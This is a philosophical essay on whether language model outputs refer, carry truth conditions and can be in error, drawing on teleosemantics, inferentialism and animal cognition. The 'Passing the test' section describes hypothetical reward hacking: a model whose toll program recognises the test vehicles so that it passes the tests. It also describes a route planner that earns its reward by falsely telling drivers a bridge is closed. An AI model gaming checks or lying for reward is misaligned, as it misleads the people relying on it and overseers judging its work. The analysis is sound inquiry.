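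The station's engineers planned the types of sentence their computer would produce, whereas no one planned what a chatbot would output about bats. But the user's question can often make up for the lack of a plan. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that the prompt may supply the comparison class for "tall" in an output. They also imagine a user who asks whether any mammals can fly and is told that a bat can. If a prompt can settle what "tall" means, it is hard to see why this question doesn't settle what "bat" means. If a context leaves two readings open, the output is ambiguous between them rather than meaningless.

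In support of (2), they point out that "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but each layer then changes it according to the surrounding words, and researchers can often tell a word's senses apart from the resulting vectors. So the state that leads a model to output "bat" in an answer about mammals differs from the one that leads it to do so in an answer about cricket. Such a state partly fits what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention, an internal state that corresponds to one meaning and explains the speaker's use of the word. But the difference between the states doesn't show that the first is about animals and not just about the kind of text in which people mention animals.

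They also observe that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can process amino acids or brain scans as easily as text, and cannot detect which it is processing. But nerve cells carry signals from the eye and the ear in much the same form, and nobody concludes from this that people can't see. Their argument that models learn only to predict tokens risks the redescription fallacy. Premise (2) may still be true, but these arguments don't establish it.

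Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a sharper objection to derivative meaning. Suppose people had spoken English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and had produced exactly the same strings of text. A model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. They infer that models respond to the statistics of text and not to its intelligibility. However, the text would still be intelligible to speakers of English\*, so the example can't test whether models respond to intelligibility. It does show that a model's workings don't fix what its words mean, but Twin Earth already showed the same about people. A photocopier would also reproduce an English\* book exactly as it reproduces an English one, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies preserve meaning.

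They give inferentialists a similar answer. A model may reliably pass from "A and B" to "A", but an electrical AND gate has the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false. The pattern therefore makes "and" mean conjunction only if "and" connects sentences that already have content. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on the pattern alone, but not to someone who thinks the sentences inherit their content from English speakers.

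### The bridge on each account

| Account | What connects "The bridge is open" to this bridge | When the bridge is closed, the output is |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The history of the words, if the model belongs to the speech community | False, if the model belongs |
| Koch | Training that keeps words in their existing use | False |
| Wheeler | The designers' aim of producing true answers | False, and a failure of the design |
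| Lederman and Mahowald | Copying, from the training text and the driver's question | False, as a photocopied notice would be |
| Grindrod | An existing practice that the model joins as a consumer | False |
| Cappelen and Dever | The main source of the information, with function for "is open" | False |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Only the driver's reading | Meaningless, though her reading of it is false |

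"The bridge" is not a name, and the training text mentions thousands of bridges. The driver's question about her way to work determines which one is meant. Lederman and Mahowald can easily explain this because they count the user's prompt among the texts a model copies from. An account that mentions only training has more difficulty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to Cappelen and Dever that if a boxer is the dominant source of the name "Muhammad", a bank's system would refer to the boxer whenever it told some other Muhammad his credit score. By the same reasoning, "the bridge" might always refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. Cappelen and Dever's principle must therefore also cover information from the conversation.

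Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain why chatbots are useful. The driver treats the output as if a competent speaker had produced it, and so often learns something true. They would say the same of an ant's trail that looked like the sentence. But the chatbot's answer depends on reports by people who crossed the bridge, while the trail would have read "open" whatever anyone had written about it. Accounts based on inheritance can explain this difference by the history of the words, but an account based only on the reader's pretence has to explain it separately.

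### When model text re-enters usage

Models now pass names on to speakers as well as taking them from speakers, so a model can be a link in a chain of use whether or not it refers to anything itself. Suppose a woman new to the town first learns the name "Mill Bridge" from a chatbot. When she tells her husband that Mill Bridge is open, she seems to be talking about the bridge, just as she would if she had learned the name from a photocopied map.

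Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, ask what happens to a language when people adopt a lot of text from models. They cite estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that models had helped to write up to 24 per cent of the text of corporate press releases by late that year. These figures don't measure changes in what words mean. Liapis and Panagopoulos insist that frequency alone doesn't make a phrase correct. On their account, a pattern from model text becomes a norm when people correct departures from it, expect one another to follow it, or write it into templates and style guides. For example, teachers, rather than the model, would create a norm if they adopted a chatbot's phrases for marking essays, put them into the marking scheme and then marked down pupils who wrote differently.

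Reference can also change in this way. Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding that later speakers passed on. If chatbots kept confusing Mill Bridge with the footbridge upstream, and enough people followed them, the name might eventually refer to the footbridge. "Mill Bridge is open" would then be true or false depending on whether the footbridge was open. The community's use of the name would have changed which bridge the sentence was about, but it still wouldn't determine whether that bridge was open.

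A model might also make up a name for a bridge that doesn't exist. If travel websites repeated the name and later models trained on those websites, people could trace it back through many earlier uses without ever reaching a bridge. The name would be in established use but wouldn't refer to anything.

A change in the meaning of "open" could go further. Suppose people came to rely on assistants so heavily that they called a bridge open whenever the assistants listed it as open. If they found the barrier lowered and said, "So it wasn't open after all", the word would still describe the state of the bridge. If they said, "It's open, but you can't get across", the word would now describe the listing, and their claims would answer to the assistants' output instead of the bridge. This change would not make the old claims true, since people made them when "open" still meant that cars could cross.

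### What inheritance would settle

If words in a model's output inherit their reference from human speakers, "The bridge is open" has truth conditions and is true only if the bridge is open. If the bridge is closed this afternoon, the sentence is false, even if the whole town and every rater would accept it. The model doesn't need eyes or a body for this, and on Koch's account it doesn't even need a mind.

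However, inheritance secures so much because it requires so little of whatever produces the words. A photocopied notice that the bridge is open has the same truth conditions as the original, but if the bridge is closed, the copier hasn't made a mistake. Luke, by contrast, has a claim to withdraw when his teacher tells him that Gödel, not Peano, proved incompleteness. The history of the name "Peano" doesn't make the claim his, since the name had the same history in the article he read. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

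Lederman and Mahowald find some evidence that models have intentions to refer, but such intentions would not be enough to make a model's claims answer to the world. A model that intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre would be referring to him, but it need not be trying to get anything right about him, since liars also refer to the people they lie about. A model could inherit reference to the bridge and output "open" every day. The sentence would be false whenever the bridge was closed, but nothing in the history of its words would make this a failure by the model.

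## What training gives a model the function of doing

A heart that stops pumping has failed at its function, even if nobody has ever seen the animal. Teleosemantics tries to explain error in thought in a similar way, by holding that what a state represents depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. Roughly, a state represents the condition that must hold for it to perform its function, and it misrepresents when that condition doesn't hold. If training gives a language model's states functions of this kind, a false output such as "The bridge is open" could also be a failure by the model.

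According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents of these theories generally take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or another natural process of selection, favoured it for doing. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses the example of salivary glands. The glands also add a little to an animal's weight, but their function is to secrete saliva, because that is what helped animals that had them. A blocked gland still has this function even though it secretes nothing. Because a thing can fail to perform its function, these theories leave room for error, which theories based on causes alone did not.

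### The frog and the fly

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in a frog's eye that respond strongly to small, dark, moving objects. The frog snaps at such objects, which in a pond are mostly flies. It will starve among dead flies because they don't move, and it will snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog is mistaken when it snaps at the pellet.

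Millikan looks at what the signal is used for, which is to trigger the tongue. This helped past frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so on her view the signal means something like "food there", and the pellet makes it false. Karen Neander looks instead at what the cells can detect. They respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so she takes the signal to mean "small dark moving thing". The pellet fits that description, so the signal is correct even though the frog gets no food. On her view, a frog would misrepresent if its cells were damaged and fired when nothing was moving.

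Jerry Fodor used the frog case against teleosemantics in general. Where all the small dark moving things are flies, a frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark moving things, so natural selection can't favour one habit over the other. According to a PhilPapers summary of *teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to them is that they can't give states determinate functions and so can't give them determinate contents. One response is to accept both contents. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond to long thin shapes that move lengthwise, as worms do. A biologist refers to the shape to explain how toads find worms, and to the worms to explain why detecting that shape helped toads survive.

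Kripke's sceptic would add stranger candidates. The small network that engineers trained on sums of numbers up to 56 would have earned the same rewards for computing quus. Millikan answered this kind of worry in 1990 with the male hoverfly, which chases females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image crosses his eye. Past hoverflies also conformed to countless quus-like rules, which differ from this one only in situations that never arose. But the extra clauses in those rules don't help explain how the males caught females. Likewise, the clause about numbers from 57 upwards explains none of the network's rewards. The network's function is therefore to add, and its answer of 115 to 68 + 57 is a mistake. If Millikan is right, the engineers can use this function to tell which outputs are errors, which a list of the network's dispositions didn't let them do.

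Her answer doesn't settle the dispute about the frog, because both the fly and the small dark thing help explain why frogs survived. Language models raise the same difficulty. A true answer about a bridge usually resembles what people write, pleases raters and passes whatever test there is.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They start from Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so they ask how a vector could be about anything except other vectors. They find that researchers use "grounding" for five different things.

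| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the movement of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of what one of them said | Asking someone to repeat a garbled remark |
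| Epistemic | A word and a store of knowledge | A medical program that looks up symptoms in its rules |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them connects to the world. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist in the inferences people draw with them. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) rejects their solution but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

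Their account of referential grounding has two requirements. First, a state of the system has to carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system has to use that information. Second, the state needs a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they did. In the Kanizsa illusion, three notched discs appear to have a white triangle lying on top of them. Some of the cells then respond to an edge that isn't there, and so fail to perform their function.

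A model limited to text can meet the first requirement only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is enough, as it is for people who learn from testimony. They add that even the form of writing reflects the world, because people tend to report events in the order they happened, as Caesar did in "I came, I saw, I conquered".

The second requirement is harder to meet because pretraining rewards only token prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a model's proximate function and ask whether the model also has an ultimate function, which it achieves by predicting tokens. Their clearest case is a simplified form of training on human feedback, in which judges compare answers only by factual accuracy. This training preserves internal states that carry information about the world because they help produce accurate answers, so carrying that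 information becomes their function. They can have this function even if the model is often wrong, just as a nervous animal that often mistakes shadows for predators still has states whose function is to detect predators.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have changed their argument since the first version in 2023, which relied on human feedback and, to a lesser extent, on what a model learns from examples in its prompt. In a 2025 revision, they argued that pretraining alone might be enough in some limited domains. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the two requirements and the conclusion that models can meet them without images or a body. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they describe human feedback as the most straightforward route and the argument about pretraining as more tentative. They also suggest that a model's states may have "alien" contents, which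 don't match human concepts. If so, the state behind the word "open" might concern some feature of roads that English has no word for, and the sentence could be false while the state was correct.

Grindrod objects that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, so it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training determined whether the model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is separate from performing impressively, since very simple animals have states with content and a system could do impressive things without any. The reply seems right, because a short stage of training can change what a network's states are for even if it adds little to what the network can do.

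### Profiles in place of hooks

Coelho Mollo and Millière say a representation refers by "hooking onto" something. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of their account but thinks this image makes reference seem like a line from one word to one object. We can't inspect such a line in another person, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to it later in the conversation. Rhee calls the whole pattern a referential profile. It includes the descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes that together focus an expression on a particular thing or situation.

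Rhee thinks language models lack the human form of these profiles, which depends on perception, a body and responsibility to others. But people's dealings with the world leave traces in how they use words, and training turns those traces into numerical relations. Many profiles have to share the same weights, and the context brings out the one that fits. Rhee cites research that found patterns inside models corresponding to particular entities. In 2024, for instance, researchers at Anthropic identified one in a Claude model that became active when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned in any of several languages or shown in a picture. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in answers about other things. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, acquired through language.

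A profile could explain how a model keeps the driver's bridge separate from the footbridge upstream, which a chain of uses leading back to each bridge doesn't do. But a profile doesn't specify what the model's states have to get right. Suppose one network learns a profile of a bridge from engineers' reports, and another learns a profile of an imaginary bridge from a long series of novels. Both might answer questions, distinguish cases and accept corrections equally well. To explain why the first network's states ought to match a real bridge, we need something more, such as a function.

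### Matching the text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining tends to favour states that track the situations a text describes, because there are far more possible descriptions than situations. Thousands of sentences might report that a bridge is closed. A network could memorise which words follow each one, but it would use fewer resources if it represented the closure once and predicted the words from that.

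Coelho Mollo and Millière take their main evidence from Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they altered the activity so that one disc changed sides, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these internal states have the function of carrying information about the board.

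Othello is an unusually favourable case, as they recognise. They mention its fixed rules, but it also matters that a complete transcript determines the position. A network that tracks what follows from the list of moves therefore also tracks the board, and training on transcripts can't reward one at the expense of the other. With the driver's bridge, the text and the facts can disagree. Suppose a blogger who hasn't heard about the crack writes on the afternoon of the closure that the bridge is open. States that track what the writer believed would predict this text better than states that track the bridge, and the same holds for every mistaken or dishonest text. Where writers are well informed, training rewards both kinds of state equally. So pretraining mostly gives a model's states the function of matching the speakers, and that function extends to the world only where what people write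 can't differ from the facts.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what makes a state a belief. They grant that a model's states may represent the world, but point out that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, not for all representations. Someone who imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant represents something false, but does nothing wrong. If she believed it, the belief would be defective simply because it was false, even if it made her more confident in the kitchen.

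Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard for a pretrained model's states is how well they help capture the training data, even if the network builds a detailed model of the world. A simplified, false model of the world might predict the text more efficiently than an accurate one, and it would then be doing what it was supposed to do. They also argue that people ought to have consistent beliefs because the world they learn from contains no contradictions. Text collected from the internet contains many, so a pretrained model that reproduced them would be learning its data well.

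This shows that a state can have truth conditions without answering to the world in the sense that matters here. A pretrained network's state might falsely represent the bridge as open without having failed at anything, just as an imagining can be false without failing.

### Pleasing the raters

Training on human feedback can change the standard. Hofweber and colleagues think that if raters reward truthful answers, a model's states can acquire the goal of being true and so become beliefs. The same could happen, they say, if a camera made the states responsive to how things are, or if developers pretrained the model on text they had chosen for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not give the states that goal.

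The last suggestion is doubtful. When developers choose true documents, truth explains why those documents are in the collection, but the training doesn't reward truth. If a false sentence slipped in, the penalty for failing to predict it would be the same as for any other sentence. Training would also favour the same states in two networks trained on identical documents, even if one collection was chosen for truth and the other was assembled by luck.

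Hofweber and colleagues also raise a doubt about feedback. A rater can reward only what she believes to be true, so the model's states may answer to raters' beliefs instead of the facts. This parallels the dispute about the frog, with the rater's approval corresponding to the small dark thing and the truth to the fly.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers about bridges, one true and one false in each pair. They prefer the true answer in 900 cases. In the other 100, they prefer the false one because they share a misconception, such as that a bridge with no barrier across it must be open. States that track the bridges would earn the reward 900 times, and states that track what raters believe would earn it 1,000 times, so training would favour the second kind. But suppose the 100 wrong preferences were random slips that couldn't be predicted from the questions or answers. On average,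 no general strategy could then earn more than 900 rewards, and tracking the bridges would do as well as any. Fallible raters can therefore still give a model's states the function of matching the world, provided that their errors don't follow a pattern the model can learn.

Raters who check facts remove some of these patterns. If each rater telephones the road authority before she chooses, she prefers "closed" because the bridge is closed, and the state of the bridge explains the reward. The reward still depends on her approval, which comes later in the chain, but an internal state doesn't automatically represent whatever comes last. Food helped frogs only because well-fed frogs had more offspring, and nobody thinks a frog's signal means "offspring". Checking has to cover the subject in question, since raters who carefully check dates in history may let claims about local roads pass. Coelho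 Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the training emphasised factual accuracy.

The driver's question shows another limit. A model that answers from its weights alone has no information about this morning's closure, however careful its raters were. The state that leads it to output "open" can at most carry information about the bridge's usual condition when people wrote about it. If carrying that information is its function, the state is performing its function this afternoon, even though the sentence on the driver's screen is false. The English present tense makes the sentence about the bridge now, but the state's content depends on what training could make it track. If developers trained a model to answer from live camera pictures, the state could concern the bridge as it is now.

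### Passing the test

Suppose the developers of such a model reward it whenever its answer agrees with a sensor on the barrier. If the sensor works throughout training, the position of the barrier explains both the reading and the reward. If the sensor jams a month later, the model may still output "closed" when the camera shows the barrier down, and that answer is correct even though it differs from the sensor's reading. Suppose instead that the sensor had jammed in the "up" position whenever it rained during training, and the camera showed the rain. Training would then have rewarded the answer "open" on wet days, whatever the position of the barrier. The states behind that answer would have the function of matching the sensor, so answering "open" on a wet day with the barrier down would be a success by that standard.

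A test can fail in the same way when a model learns to game it. Developers might ask a model to write a program that calculates tolls, and test each attempt on the same twenty vehicles. A program that recognises those vehicles and prints the expected amounts will pass, even if it charges every other vehicle nothing. If training keeps rewarding such programs, the model's states that help it recognise the tests survive because they do so, and the model acquires the function of passing the tests. The developers wanted correct tolls, but their intention doesn't determine what they selected for. If they generate new vehicles for every attempt, recognising particular vehicles no longer works, and training favours states that track how tolls depend on weight and number of axles.

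Proof checkers are much harder to game. A mathematician states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Barring bugs in the checker, a proof passes exactly when it is valid, so there is no equivalent of the jammed sensor. People choose the axioms and rules but not what follows from them, so the standard isn't agreement among speakers, and a proof can overturn what every mathematician expected.

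The checker's standard is still narrower than mathematical truth. Gödel's 1931 result implies that any consistent formal system of the usual kind, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Somebody also has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If she accidentally includes a self-contradictory assumption, the checker will accept proofs of both her theorem and its negation, because anything follows from a contradiction. And a checker could confirm that a girder of certain dimensions carries ten tonnes according to certain equations, but not that the girder in the actual bridge has those dimensions or is free of cracks.

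In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that systems act over long periods and learn from rewards based on signals from the environment, such as a heart rate, an exam result, a crop yield or the amount of energy used. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a rater scores an answer without seeing what would happen if anyone acted on it. An expert may approve a recipe that produces a bad cake. She may also reject a good method because she doesn't see why it would work, so a system trained on her judgements can't get far beyond them. People may still take part, for example by reporting how the cake tasted after eating it. They would also choose the goals, and their feedback could adjust how the system combines the signals.

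This proposal ties the reward more closely to the world than a rater's opinion does. If developers rewarded a route planner by how quickly drivers arrived, one that sent them to closed bridges would lose rewards even if every rater had approved its directions. But each signal is still an instrument's reading. A phone shaken by hand will count steps nobody walked, and if this happened often enough in training, a fitness assistant could acquire the function of raising the count.

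Rewarding a model for good consequences can also reward it for saying false things. Suppose the bridge is open but slow, and the planner tells drivers "The bridge is closed," so they take the ford and arrive sooner. The planner earns its reward by saying something false. Some of its inner states may have the function of matching conditions on the bridge, since it needs them to choose the best route, while its sentences have the function of getting drivers to take that route. A liar's beliefs and words are related in the same way. To give the sentences the function of being true, developers would have to reward the planner for their truth, which requires something in the training to compare them with the facts.

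### A function that someone else imposed

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak compared a language model to a PID controller, a device that keeps a furnace at a steady temperature or a car at a steady speed. Engineers adjust the controller until it works, as they adjust a language model's weights, and in both cases people decide what counts as success. One could add that a model doesn't necessarily have a reason to give true answers just because its trainers had reasons to reward them. In the same way, a blunt knife has no reason to be sharp, even though someone made it to cut.

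A teleosemanticist can reply that frogs didn't choose their functions either. If a function could give a state content only when the system had chosen it, frogs would have no contentful states, and neither would the cells in our own visual cortex. It also makes little difference that humans do the selecting. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs for generations to watch and gather sheep, but what a dog sees doesn't depend on a shepherd interpreting it. And trainers can't give a model a function simply by wanting it to have one, as the developers of the toll program found. The function comes from what the training actually favoured, which the trainers may have to investigate.

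One difficulty with the reply is that it also implies that a controller engineers adjusted by trial and error has a state that represents the furnace's temperature. A teleosemanticist can accept this as a very simple case of content or look for a further requirement that the controller doesn't meet. Cojocariu offers such a requirement, since he holds that organisms achieve grounding in a "concern-laden encounter with the world". Sheepdogs get hungry and tired, and sheep matter to them in a way that bridges may not matter to any model. But an edge-detecting cell can respond to an edge that isn't there, even though it has no concerns of its own. Cojocariu would have to show why the cell's error depends on the concerns of the animal it belongs to.

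The reply also leaves part of the objection unanswered. It explains how a state can be wrong, but the frog has no idea that its signal about the pellet was wrong, and nobody would ask it to reconsider. Toribio calls this mindless misrepresentation. Developers could reward a model for noticing that a closure notice contradicts its earlier answer and for withdrawing that answer. The model would then have states with the function of detecting its own mistakes, and unlike the frog, it would do something about them. But a history of rewards doesn't settle whether the model would thereby treat the notice as a reason, which is the question McDowell raised about inputs in general.

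Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models with identical weights can differ in what functions their states have. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. It would produce the same outputs, but its states would have no functions, so none of its outputs would be correct or incorrect except as people interpreted them. In a second case, a network that has only been pretrained happens to end up with the same weights as a model also trained on human feedback. States that gained a world-involving function from feedback in one model would lack that function in the other. If the driver asked both models about the bridge, the same calculation would produce the same false sentence, but on this view only one of them might have failed to do what its states were for. That difference in function can explain how the states came to be there,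 but it can't be a reason that guides either model, because it has no effect on what either does.

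## Whether systems without language can get the world right or wrong

On Millikan's account, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has a false signal in its brain, even though it has no language. Brandom, Davidson and McDowell think that a creature can have true or false beliefs only if it has concepts, and that it gets concepts by learning a language. The disagreement extends to learned models that don't use language, such as those that sort photographs, plan moves in games or predict the shapes of proteins. Scientists check these models' results against the world, but if error requires concepts and language, only the scientists can be mistaken, not the models.

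### Parrots, thermostats and iron

Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares a person who reports that a ball is red with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" in front of red things, and with a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. All three respond reliably to a certain kind of circumstance. So does a piece of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others, but nobody thinks iron has the concept of damp. Since almost everything responds reliably to something, reliable response can't be enough for having a concept.

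Brandom, following Sellars, holds that the person differs from the parrot in being able to tell what follows from "That's red" and what it rules out. The parrot doesn't treat its words as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" or implying "That's coloured". Brandom finds it easy but uninformative to say only that the person is aware of the colour and the parrot isn't. On the account he takes from Sellars, having a concept consists partly in knowing how it bears on others, so nobody can have just one. In a lecture on Sellars, Brandom describes the difference between parrot and person as one between sentience, the capacity to feel, and sapience. For Sellars's purposes, it doesn't matter that parrots can feel and thermostats can't.

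Inference also explains how the person can be wrong. If she says "That's red" about a white wall under a red lamp, her claim implies that the wall isn't white, so she has to withdraw it when someone switches on a normal light. The parrot squawks at the wall too, but it is responding as it always does. Only its trainer, who wanted it to respond to red things, has a reason to call the squawk a mistake.

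Brandom concludes that a response with no role in inference isn't a conceptual or even a cognitive matter. His comparison of the parrot to iron supports the first part better than the second. It shows that the parrot lacks the concept of red, but unless all representation is conceptual, something in the parrot might still represent the wall as red, and be wrong. The comparison doesn't help settle whether the parrot has such representations, because its visual system does far more than iron does.

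### A dog, an oak and a coin

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up into the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked which belief this is. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and a person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree. It is hard to say what would make one of these the dog's belief and not the other. A belief about a tree also seems to require many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and can burn, and we don't know how to tell whether a dog has them.

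We often explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them. Davidson replied that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's behaviour than to say that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and that this explanation would be reasonable but wrong.

In his main argument, Davidson claimed that anything with beliefs must be capable of surprise, and so must have the concept of a belief as something that can be true or false. For example, a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket empties the pocket and finds nothing. If he is surprised, and not merely startled, he realises that his belief was false. Davidson thought that a creature could get the concept of a belief only by communicating with others, but admitted that he didn't know how to prove this step.

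Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), finds that the argument fails on each way of understanding "the concept of belief". In a demanding sense, having the concept includes understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists test this by asking a child where someone will look for a toy that was moved while that person was out of the room. Most developmental psychologists think that children pass such tests only at about four, yet three-year-olds plainly have beliefs and talk about them. Other studies suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak, in which case the concept doesn't depend on language.

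In a weaker sense, having the concept means only understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. Davidson treated surprise as the sign of this, and infants who can't yet talk seem to show surprise. In experiments Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-olds saw a doll, then a screen that hid it, then a hand placing a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two.

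Roskies takes the infant's long look to be surprise at the mismatch between the scene and what the infant expected. Davidson could reply that the look shows only that there was a mismatch, whereas surprise in his sense requires the infant to recognise that it was wrong. This difference matters for machines because engineers can easily build a program that detects when an input differs from a prediction.

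### Having the world in view

In *Mind and World*, McDowell distinguished living in an environment from having the world in view, a distinction he took from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. A fox's environment consists of problems and opportunities that matter to its life, and the fox may respond to a gap in a hedge as a way out. A farmer can look at the same gap with no wish to go through it, wonder when it appeared and consider whether it is only a shadow. She can make a judgement about the gap, and that judgement can be false.

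McDowell accepted that animals perceive, feel pain and fear, and deal intelligently with their surroundings. If the fox runs at a shadow, he could say that its sensitivity to gaps has misled it, but not that it has made a false judgement. The fox has still got something wrong about the hedge, in a sense that McDowell leaves largely unexplained. Evans, Tyler Burge and Millikan each offer an explanation.

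### Content without concepts

Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that perception gives people information in a form that doesn't depend on their concepts. Someone looking at a paint chart can see differences between hundreds of shades but may have concepts for only twenty or so. Concepts also combine freely, so anyone who can think that the barrier is red and the van is white can also think that the barrier is white. Perceptual states don't have to combine in this way. A person who hears a buzz on her left is ready to turn left. Evans thought this readiness helps determine where she hears the buzz as coming from, even if she has no concept of that direction.

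McDowell replied that someone looking at the paint chart can think of a colour as "that shade" and recognise it again for a while, and that this is enough to have a concept of it. This may be true of people, but it presupposes that they already have the concept of a shade, so it doesn't show whether a dog sees colours in a way that can be right or wrong.

Evans explained error by distinguishing the source of a piece of information from how the information presents it. If a dirty filter makes a white swan look grey in a photograph, the photograph is still of that swan. It is inaccurate, as a map can be, but it doesn't make a statement that is true or false. However, Evans held that such information amounts to conscious perception only in a creature that can think and reason about it.

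Burge rejected this condition in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) as one form of a general mistake he called Individual Representationalism. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* describes this as the view that an individual can represent things objectively only by also representing the conditions that make this possible. One such condition might be the difference between appearance and reality. Burge objected that, on this view, infants and most animals could not perceive the things around them. He thought that a visual system operates according to certain principles without representing them, just as the planets move according to Kepler's laws without representing those laws.

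### Why a door doesn't seem to grow

A two-metre-high door ten metres away produces an image of the same size in the eye as a one-metre-high door five metres away. The light reaching the eye therefore doesn't determine the door's size. The visual system arrives at a size by automatic processes that the perceiver knows nothing about. As she walks towards the door, its image grows, but the door doesn't appear to grow. Psychologists call this size constancy, and people have similar constancies for shape and colour. Burge holds that constancies are sufficient for perceiving things outside the body, and conjectures that they are also necessary.

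The same processes can produce errors. An Ames room is distorted but looks rectangular through a peephole, so a person in the far corner looks tiny beside someone of the same height in the near corner. The viewer's eyes are working normally, but her perceptual state singles out a particular person and attributes to him a height he doesn't have. Burge calls such a state accurate or inaccurate, rather than true or false, because it isn't a proposition. The state attributes a height only to something in front of the viewer, whereas a person with concepts can also think about height in general.

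Burge used the same idea to exclude the thermostat. Describing its bending metal strip explains its behaviour just as well as saying that it represents the room as cold. He thinks that psychologists can't explain vision without mentioning accuracy and error. He also denied that accuracy is just success in performing a biological function. If an animal often fled from shadows, the exercise might make it stronger, so its false alarms could help it survive. Millikan could answer that the function of each alarm is to get the animal away from a predator, which a false alarm fails to do even if it helps the animal in another way.

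The boundary between perception and mere sensing is hard to draw even among animals. Salmon find their way back to the stream where they hatched partly by smell. Burge denies that they perceive the stream by smell because, as far as anyone knows, their sense of smell can't determine both the direction and the distance of anything. A reviewer of *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that salmon recognise the stream's odour in constantly changing mixtures, which looks like another kind of constancy. A camera with automatic white balance has something similar. It can record a shirt as white in both lamplight and daylight, though it sometimes gets the colour wrong. If constancy is sufficient for perception, Burge has to explain why the camera doesn't perceive the shirt.

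### Signals that describe and direct

A hen that finds food calls her chicks, and they run to her. In a 1995 paper, Millikan argued that such a call both describes the place as having food and directs the chicks to come. She called signals like this pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The descriptive part is false if there is no food, and the directive part is unfulfilled if the chicks don't come. Both standards come from what the call did for earlier hens and chicks that used it successfully.

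The honeybee's dance is more precise. When a bee dances on the upright comb, the angle of her dance from the vertical corresponds to the angle between the sun and the nectar. If she dances at 40 degrees and the nectar lies at 50, the dance is wrong by 10 degrees, although bees that follow it may still fly close enough to find the nectar. Millikan calls such signals true or false, but they can also be more or less accurate. They are limited in what they can represent. A bee has no dance for "There is no nectar to the north" or "There will be nectar if it rains".

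### A classifier, a game player and a protein predictor

A bird classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and gives a probability to each species on a list. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play chess, Go and Atari video games without built-in knowledge of how they work. It learned a model that predicts how good the results of its moves will be, and it plans by trying out sequences of moves in that model. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts where the atoms will be once the chain has folded. In a 2020 competition, the organisers compared its predictions with structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone was about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

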